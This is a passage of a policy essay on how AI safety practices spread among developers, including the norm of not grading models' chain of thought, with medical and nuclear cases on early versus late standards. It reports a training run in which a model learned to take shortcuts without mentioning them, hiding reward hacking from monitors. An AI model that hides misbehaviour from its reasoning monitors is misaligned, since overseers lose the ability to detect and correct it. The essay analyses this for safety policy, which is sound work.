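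The developers may have been responding to the same events, even though this looks like rapid copying. Their models were reaching similar levels of ability in biology at about the same time, and several developers had already promised stronger safeguards at that level. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models also began to apply in August 2025. A clearer case of copying would be a developer that added a filter because a rival's had worked well, before its own tests showed a need for one or the law required it.

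It is also hard to tell whether the companies' filters are equally good. A company that says it blocks weapons requests could have a filter that withstands weeks of expert attack or one that looks for a few dozen words. Not every developer can copy the same design, either. A filter that runs on the company's servers can't prevent misuse of a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can run the model without the filter.

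For a safeguard against misuse, the last developer to adopt it matters more than the average one. Suppose one of six developers finds a much better filter, and each of the other five has a 50% chance of adopting it in any given year. On average, half of them will have it after a year, which would be very fast by the standards of steel or textiles. But the chance that all five have it is 0.5⁵, or 3%. After two years it is 0.75⁵, or 24%, and after three years 0.875⁵, or 51%. The calculation assumes the five decide independently. In practice, a lone holdout might adopt the filter sooner because it comes under heavy pressure, or later because it is the company that cares least about misuse.

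The leading developers can share information quickly when their own revenue is at stake. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that were trying to copy their models. They could also use the Forum to share information about filters, but they would have less to gain.

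### The norm against penalizing a model's reasoning

Many developers also try to keep a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), from the graders that score its work during training. They do this because training a model on its CoT can teach it to hide misbehavior from monitors.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommended this to the whole industry, but only "all else equal". It said developers might have good reason to score individual reasoning steps, even if doing so made the reasoning less honest. It also declined to recommend publishing models' raw reasoning, because public scrutiny could tempt companies to tidy it up. A law requiring developers to publish the reasoning might therefore undermine the norm.

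Google has since published a good example of what the norm is meant to prevent. In a small training run that wasn't part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, the model used terms related to shortcuts 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

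Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

This was a single small run that Google analyzed itself, but the comparison run makes it fairly clear that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

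### Which developers follow the norm

Three of the leading developers follow the norm in principle, and all three have broken it by accident.

| **Developer** | **Position** | **Known lapses** |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Policy against grading reasoning in reinforcement learning | Several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| **Anthropic** | Treats recent cases as errors; its priorities were unclear when it trained Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
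| **Google DeepMind** | Doesn't penalize reasoning | One small run outside its products |
| **Meta** | Own policy unclear; belongs to the Forum, which recommends the norm | None known |
| **xAI** | Had made no public statement by late 2025 | None known |

Developers outside this group have sometimes done the opposite. In technical reports from 2025, DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that do not belong to the Forum, described scoring models' reasoning as part of training.

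Anthropic's lapses were the most extensive. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to graders in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI models under control, guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. If so, the obstacle was similar to the one Szulanski found, since the company was willing to follow the practice but hadn't made it routine.

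In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. OpenAI then built an automated system to look for such mistakes and discovered that the company had made them too. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes the mistakes and reports that the company found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out subtler effects. Specialists had been wrong about which company was keeping to the norm, and they learned of the lapses only because OpenAI looked for them and published what it found.

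Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra worry the mistakes should cause. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. But a model could have learned to stop mentioning rare, alarming goals without its overall monitorability score changing. Redwood's reviewer put the chance of something like this at around 3%. Outsiders can't narrow this estimate much because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret.

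Following the norm may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning honest. Training a model to produce acceptable answers can also change how it reasons, even if no grader sees the reasoning, and new models can learn patterns of reasoning from older models' outputs. Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's mainly because of this indirect pressure, and that the accidents mattered less.

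Better tests would help outsiders compare the results. In April 2026 OpenAI released some of its monitorability tests for others to use (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at launch because no test for it existed yet. But a poor score wouldn't prove that a developer had broken the norm, because things other than training on the reasoning could also produce that ability.

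This norm was also easy to spread. It costs little, the reason for it is simple, and any developer can repeat the experiments behind it. Developers also benefit when their models reason honestly, since it helps them find faults in training. The norm's adoption by three leading companies is therefore weak evidence that they would copy an expensive safeguard as readily.

Even so, each company needed a way to detect errors, as well as good intentions, to follow the practice. Redwood estimates that a reliable check would have taken Anthropic a couple of person-weeks to build. If 8% of episodes are faulty, an inspector who reads 100 at random has about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of seeing no faulty ones. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so the same inspection would have missed it about 99% of the time. Finding an error that rare takes an automated search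 like OpenAI's.

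## What early standards and late standards have cost

A rule can spread a practice faster than voluntary copying, but officials may choose the wrong practice or wait too long for evidence. Nobody yet knows which of today's AI safety practices will turn out to be mistakes. Medicine and nuclear power have older cases, in which researchers have worked out what went wrong and how long it took to fix.

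### Antibiotics within four hours

In 2004 Medicare's national standards cut the time hospitals had to give pneumonia patients their first dose of antibiotics from eight hours after arrival to four. The change had evidence behind it, though NEJM Journal Watch calls it inexplicable. *Timing of antibiotic administration and outcomes for Medicare patients* (Houck, Bratzler and colleagues, 2004) examined the records of a national sample of 18,209 patients. According to *The case for faster treatment for community acquired pneumonia* in Today's Hospitalist, 11.6% of patients who got antibiotics within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those who waited longer.

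The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, used the same four-hour limit. Its rationale, in *Initial Antibiotic Received Within 4 Hours of Hospital Arrival*, acknowledges that several small prospective studies had not consistently found a benefit from faster treatment. Patients with confusing symptoms also take longer to diagnose and may be more likely to die anyway, so slow treatment could have been a sign of a difficult case rather than a cause of death.

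Houck and colleagues studied patients who had pneumonia, but an emergency doctor who sees someone with a cough needs time to find out whether it comes from pneumonia, asthma or heart failure. Because hospitals were timed and their scores were public, the safest course for a hospital was to give antibiotics before the doctor knew.

*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis in the first half of 2003 with those admitted in the first half of 2005. The share treated within four hours rose from 53.8% to 65.8%, but the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9%. The number of patients who turned out not to have pneumonia rose from about 48 to about 131. Mortality didn't change significantly.

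Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, also found that diagnoses were less accurate after the limit changed. The average wait for antibiotics fell only from 167 minutes to 158, because the typical patient was already getting them well within four hours before the change. American Medical News (2008) reports that another study linked overuse of antibiotics under the measure to a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile*, a dangerous gut infection, at a small rural hospital.

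The damage may not have been widespread. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) used a national survey of 13,042 emergency visits by adults with breathing problems. After public reporting began, the share of visits in which doctors diagnosed pneumonia rose from 10% to 11%, and the share in which they gave antibiotics rose from 34% to 35%. The survey couldn't show whether the diagnoses were right, but false diagnoses nationwide should have raised both figures more. The rule probably led some hospitals to treat the wrong patients, perhaps where money depended on the score, while most carried on much as before.

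*Evidence behind the 4-hour rule for initiation of antibiotic therapy* (2008) reviewed 13 observational studies, whose results ranged from a large benefit to an increase in deaths, and concluded that the evidence didn't justify the priority given to four hours. The Joint Commission moved to a six-hour limit for patients discharged from January 2009, and hospitals could leave out cases where the diagnosis was unclear. The six-hour measure ended on December 31, 2011, according to *Joint Commission retires 4 out of 6 measures*. Officials took about five years to loosen the rule and eight to drop it.

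In a 2008 analysis of what went wrong, Wachter and colleagues recommend that people who write quality measures include a way to reassess them. They also suggest judging hospitals by bands of performance instead of expecting a perfect score. If a hospital must treat every pneumonia patient within four hours, it has to treat nearly everyone who might have pneumonia. If it only needs to reach 85%, it can give its doctors time to think about the doubtful cases.

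### A sepsis protocol from one trial

In septic shock, an infection causes a collapse in blood pressure that can starve the organs of oxygen. In 2001 Emanuel Rivers and colleagues published a trial of early goal-directed therapy, a six-hour protocol for treating the condition in the emergency department. Doctors gave fluids until the pressure in a large vein reached a target, then used drugs to raise blood pressure. If the blood returning to the heart still carried too little oxygen, they gave transfusions, or drugs to strengthen the heartbeat.

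The trial had 263 patients at one American hospital. *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* reports that 30.5% of patients on the protocol died, compared with 46.5% of those who got standard treatment, and that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign added the protocol to its international guidelines in 2004.

A 16-point fall in deaths is enormous, but with so few patients the true fall could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4 points to about 28. A trial of this size can reach statistical significance only if the measured difference is about 12 points or more. If the true benefit had been 4 points, any significant result would have overstated it at least threefold. Striking results from small trials therefore tend to exaggerate the benefit, and a guideline committee that selects trials for their striking results will rely on exaggerated estimates.

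Three much larger trials tested the protocol again in the United States, in Australia and New Zealand, and in England. According to *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock*, they enrolled 4,183 patients in total and were big enough to detect a fall in the death rate of 6 to 8 percentage points. None showed a benefit. In the American trial, 21.0% of patients on the protocol died, compared with 18.9% of those on usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

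The investigators had agreed on common enrollment rules, protocols and outcomes so that they could combine their data, a collaboration NEJM Journal Watch calls impressive. The pooled analysis covered 3,723 patients at 138 hospitals. The treatment protocol they tested didn't save lives or help the sickest patients, and it kept patients on intensive support for longer and cost more.

The trial results came out in 2014 and 2015, a decade after the guideline. The damage depends on how many hospitals followed the guideline, and specialists disagree about that. Journal Watch describes the protocol as the standard of care for more than ten years, but *Trial of early, goal-directed resuscitation for septic shock*, the report of the English trial, says that adoption had been limited. Hospitals that followed the protocol wasted money and staff time and put some patients through procedures they didn't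 need, though the trials give no sign that it killed people.

The guideline may have done some good. By 2014, patients on usual care were getting early antibiotics and fluids, and far fewer of them died than in Rivers's comparison group. This was partly because they were less ill, since Rivers's patients had much higher lactate, a sign that the organs lack oxygen. But doctors may also have adopted the useful parts of the protocol. NIHR's *An emergency department protocol to restore circulation doesn’t improve outcomes* says some parts probably help and belong in usual care, though nobody knows which. Levy (2014), in *Early goal-directed therapy*, accepts that the data support treating patients without a mandatory protocol, but asks whether medicine should really go back to "do whatever you want".

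An official who requires AI developers to adopt a bundle of safeguards would face the same difficulty. If the bundle turned out to be no better than what developers did anyway, nobody would know which parts to keep.

### Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks

Waiting has a worse record in the treatment of heart attacks. Between 1959 and 1988, researchers ran 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clot blocking the artery. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (1992) combined them, adding one trial at a time in chronological order and recalculating the result after each. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the combined results showed a statistically significant fall of about a quarter in the odds of death. The remaining 25 trials, with 34,542 patients, barely changed the estimate.

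Doctors at the time didn't see it that way because no single early trial was big enough. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988), the report of the ISIS-2 trial, notes that none of the trials in the 1960s and 1970s had more than 750 patients and that their results seemed to conflict. Among ISIS-2's 17,187 patients, 9.2% of those given streptokinase died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 12.0% of those given a placebo. If the drug works that well, a trial with 750 patients has only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant benefit, so most of the early trials were bound to look like failures.

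A companion study by Elliott Antman, Joseph Lau and colleagues compared the combined results with the advice in textbooks and review articles. According to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, the study found that more than half the experts didn't recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for particular groups of patients, until 13 years after the evidence could have shown that they worked. The *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still said in 1987 that the benefits were unproven.

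Practice changed fast after the results of the very large trials came out. Greenbaum, Morris and colleagues (1995), who studied heart-attack deaths at 21 London-area hospitals, cite surveys showing that the share of British specialists routinely using the drugs rose from 2% in 1987 to 68% in 1989. Before then, nobody had assembled the evidence needed to persuade doctors.

### What the delay cost

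Greenbaum and colleagues estimate that by 1991, changes in treatment since 1979 were saving about 600 lives a year in their region, or about 10,500 a year across the United Kingdom. These figures are too high to attribute to one drug. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of death in their hospitals fell by 46%, while streptokinase cut the odds by 25% in ISIS-2, so other improvements must have contributed.

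A rougher calculation estimates the effect of the drug alone. The region's hospitals bought 3,554 doses of streptokinase in 1991. ISIS-2 found 28 fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients treated, so those doses would have saved about 100 lives. Scaled up to the whole country by the factor that Greenbaum and colleagues used, that is about 1,700 lives a year. *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) dates very strong evidence of benefit to 1977, about ten years before doctors widely recommended the drug. At 1,700 lives a year, a ten-year delay amounts to about 17,000 preventable deaths in one country.

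This assumes that British hospitals could have used the drug as widely in 1977 as they did in 1991, which is doubtful. The older regimens took much longer to give, and fewer patients may have arrived in time. If hospitals had used the drug only a third as much, the delay would still have led to nearly 6,000 deaths. On the other hand, 28 lives saved per 1,000 patients is near the bottom of the range that Boersma, Maas and colleagues found in a later analysis of 22 trials. Their estimates ran from 26 to 65 and were highest for patients treated soonest.

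The loss continued even after guidelines recommended the drugs. Using a model, A. Mark Fendrick and colleagues estimate that more than 4,000 additional lives a year could be saved in the United States if every patient who qualified under the guidelines got the drugs with aspirin.

By this measure the late standard did far more damage than the two early ones. But the comparison makes acting early look better than it is, because streptokinase worked. Egger and Davey Smith point to magnesium, another treatment for heart attacks. By 1990, seven small trials together showed a large fall in deaths, and in 1993 other researchers called for doctors to adopt it without delay. Then a trial with about 50,000 patients found no effect. An official who acted as soon as the combined trials looked convincing would have adopted magnesium as well as streptokinase.

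Recalculating after every trial also makes false alarms more common. If researchers check a useless treatment once at the usual 5% level, it has a 5% chance of seeming to help or harm. If they check ten times as equal batches of data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A stricter threshold for each check reduces this problem but causes some delay.

Magnesium was harmless, but Antman and colleagues found that one class of drugs for irregular heartbeats, which doctors had given to heart-attack patients as a precaution, significantly increased deaths. A standard requiring those drugs would have caused more deaths in hospitals that followed it.

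### Lock-in to one kind of reactor

A choice of reactor design is harder to reverse than a medical guideline when the evidence changes, because a hospital can stop giving a drug the next day but a power company can't replace a reactor it has just built. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that the industry had settled on light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow down neutrons, without good evidence that they were the best design.

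The US Navy chose light water for submarines in the early 1950s, partly because the reactors were compact, which matters much less on land. American companies then had a head start in building light-water reactors for power stations. They sold early plants at a loss and entered Europe with the help of government support. Designs that used gas cooling or heavy water also had supporters, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors had seemed poised to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. By the time anyone could compare the designs properly, engineers had far more experience with light water.

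A head start can favor a technology that would cost more in the long run, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100, the first gas-cooled plant costs 95, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10%. After eight light-water plants, the next costs about 73, so a company will choose it over the first gas-cooled plant at 95, and so will the company after it. Eight gas-cooled plants would have brought the cost down to about 69, but no single company has a reason to pay extra for the early ones.

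There is no way to test whether a different choice would have been better. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors, and its second generation was badly late and over budget. Canada did reasonably well with heavy water. Light water may therefore have been the right choice, made for the wrong reasons. Cowan's case is stronger on how the industry stopped comparing reactor designs than on what it lost by stopping.

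Early sales and experience locked in light-water reactors without any official body requiring them, so leaving companies free to choose doesn't guarantee that they will keep several options available. AI developers are at less risk of lock-in because rewriting a test or a policy is far cheaper than replacing a reactor. But the equipment and skills behind a safeguard may be harder to replace, particularly once a company has built its products around that safeguard.

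### One fleet and one flaw

France went further and standardized its light-water reactor designs. After the oil crisis of 1973, the state utility, EDF, built 58 reactors in three main sizes: 34 of about 900 megawatts, 20 of about 1,300 and four of about 1,450. In 2015, Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque studied the official construction costs and found that each larger size cost more than the last, but that costs fell as EDF repeated the same model. Costs rose much more for American utilities, which ordered many different designs, though changing safety rules and long delays also contributed.

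In late 2021 EDF found corrosion cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of a reactor at Civaux, one of the four largest in France. EDF shut all four as a precaution. By the following spring, 12 reactors were offline for inspection or repair of the same kind of corrosion. French nuclear output fell from about 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, its lowest in more than thirty years, during a European energy crisis. Maintenance postponed during the pandemic accounts for some of the fall.

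This was a common-cause failure, and it would have been worse if France had built only one model. Investigators traced the cracks mainly to the layout of the pipes, which French engineers had changed for the later reactors. The 900-megawatt reactors, more than half the fleet, kept an older layout and had few problems. But standardization helped with the repairs. Once EDF understood the fault at Civaux, it knew where to look elsewhere and could prepare the same replacement pipes for several plants.

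France saved money every year for decades before the loss came all at once. One could reasonably conclude that it still saved more money than it lost, because it could import electricity and repair the pipes. That conclusion would not apply if a shared flaw caused a disaster before anyone found it.

### Inspecting different plants by the same standards

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear industry standardized plant operations instead of reactor designs. Utilities already ran about 70 reactors of different designs from four manufacturers, so it was too late to make the reactors alike. That year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which wrote common operating standards, including how to train operators, plan maintenance and learn from mishaps at other sites.

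About every two years, INPO sends every plant a team of inspectors that includes engineers from rival utilities. It grades each plant and tells the industry's chief executives how their plants compare, but keeps the grades from the public. The utilities' joint insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The companies accept all this because another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, which is why Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

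INPO's private inspectors had limited power without the threat that the government would close a plant. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and the plant's managers did little. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, closed the plant after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board about management's failures, and the top executives left.

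American nuclear plants became much more reliable. Their output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% by 2002, and emergency shutdowns became far rarer. Not all of this improvement can be attributed to INPO, because the regulator had also tightened its rules, new owners had bought up badly run plants, and changes in electricity markets had rewarded companies for keeping reactors running. Every nuclear utility had joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

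In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the leak in time to prevent the damage. Still, INPO shows that an industry can hold different kinds of machines to common operating standards for decades. An AI equivalent could check whether developers investigate their incidents and fix the causes, without telling them which filter to use.

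### The two errors in one formula

These cases suggest a way to compare acting early with waiting. Let *q* be the chance that the proposed standard is wrong, *H* the extra harm it does each year if it is, and *T* the number of years it takes to discover and correct the mistake. Let *B* be the harm that a correct standard would prevent each year, and *D* the number of years until the evidence is good enough to settle the question. Acting now has the lower expected loss if

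*q* × *H* × *T* < (1 − *q*) × *B* × *D*

The left side is the expected loss from standardizing the wrong practice, and the right side is the expected loss from leaving weak practices in place. This adds time as a factor in the earlier calculation about whether a company should bind itself to a safety promise.

In a hypothetical case, a proposed standard has a 40% chance of being wrong. It does 20 units of harm a year if it is wrong and prevents 15 if it is right. Researchers need two years to find out which. The expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × 15 × 2, or 18 units. The expected loss from acting now is 0.4 × 20, or 8 units, for every year a mistake would last.

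| **Time to correct a mistake** | **Expected loss from acting now** | **Expected loss from waiting two years** | **Better choice** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | 4 | 18 | Act now |
| **2 years** | 16 | 18 | Act now, narrowly |
| **5 years** | 40 | 18 | Wait |
| **10 years** | 80 | 18 | Wait |

This official should wait only if correcting the standard would take more than two years and three months, as correcting the pneumonia rule and the sepsis guideline did. If a correction would take six months, the same uncertain standard is well worth trying.

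The speed of correcting a mistake matters much less when the evidence is good. If the chance of being wrong is 10% instead of 40%, the loss from waiting rises to 27 units and the loss from acting falls to 2 units a year, so the official should act unless a mistake would last more than 13 years. Combining the streptokinase trials would have shown roughly this position by the late 1970s.

*T* includes the time needed to discover a mistake as well as the time to change the rule. The sepsis guideline lasted ten years mainly because the large trials took that long to run. A legislature gains little by letting officials revise a rule in three months if nobody is testing whether the rule works. Likewise, *D* is useful only if someone uses the time to learn. In this example, each further year of waiting without learning anything loses another 9 units.

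The harm term, *H*, also explains why the two early medical standards did relatively little damage. Both were wrong, or at least unsupported, but the treatments were mostly safe and doctors could still do everything else they thought useful, so *H* was small. A standard that displaced a better treatment or required a dangerous one would have done more harm.

Nobody can put reliable numbers on most of these terms for AI. The cases here can't provide an estimate of *q* either, because people remember standards that failed and forget the ones that quietly worked. The formula is more useful for identifying the source of a disagreement. Two people who agree on how likely a standard is to be wrong may still disagree about whether to adopt it, because one expects a correction to take months and the other a decade.

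### How AI differs from these cases

AI changes faster than medicine, so a standard that starts out right can become wrong. Streptokinase worked on hearts in 1988 for the same reasons as in 1973, but a biology test for AI models may become useless within a year as their scores approach the maximum. If each developer released a model every three months, a mistaken standard that lasted as long as the sepsis guideline would affect about 40 of its releases. Delaying a standard can also quickly become more dangerous, because next year's models may be able to do much more harm than this year's.

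There are also far fewer AI developers than hospitals, too few for trials like the ones that tested the sepsis protocol, though developers can partly make up for this by running controlled tests on copies of one model. A small industry is easier to correct, because an official could tell all six companies about a faulty test in an afternoon, whereas evidence about streptokinase took a decade to reach doctors in thousands of hospitals.

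The hardest difference between medicine and AI to deal with is how people discover mistakes. Doctors could count deaths to learn that the sepsis protocol didn't work, but AI catastrophes are too rare to count, so a useless safeguard against one could stay in the rules indefinitely. Developers have to look for faults in other ways, as OpenAI did when it read the transcripts of its leaky protein test.

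Some harm from AI might be irreversible, and people on both sides use this as an argument. In the same invented example, suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units. If a wrong standard raised the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, perhaps by giving false reassurance, *H* would rise from 20 to 50. If nothing else changed, the official should act only if a mistake would last less than about 11 months. But if a correct standard would also lower the yearly chance by 0.3 points, *B* would rise from 15 to 45, and the limit would be about two years and eight months, a little longer than before.

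The choice between acting and waiting therefore depends on how much each changes the probability of the catastrophe, not on how large the catastrophe would be. Quick revision is worth less than the formula suggests if the catastrophe comes first.
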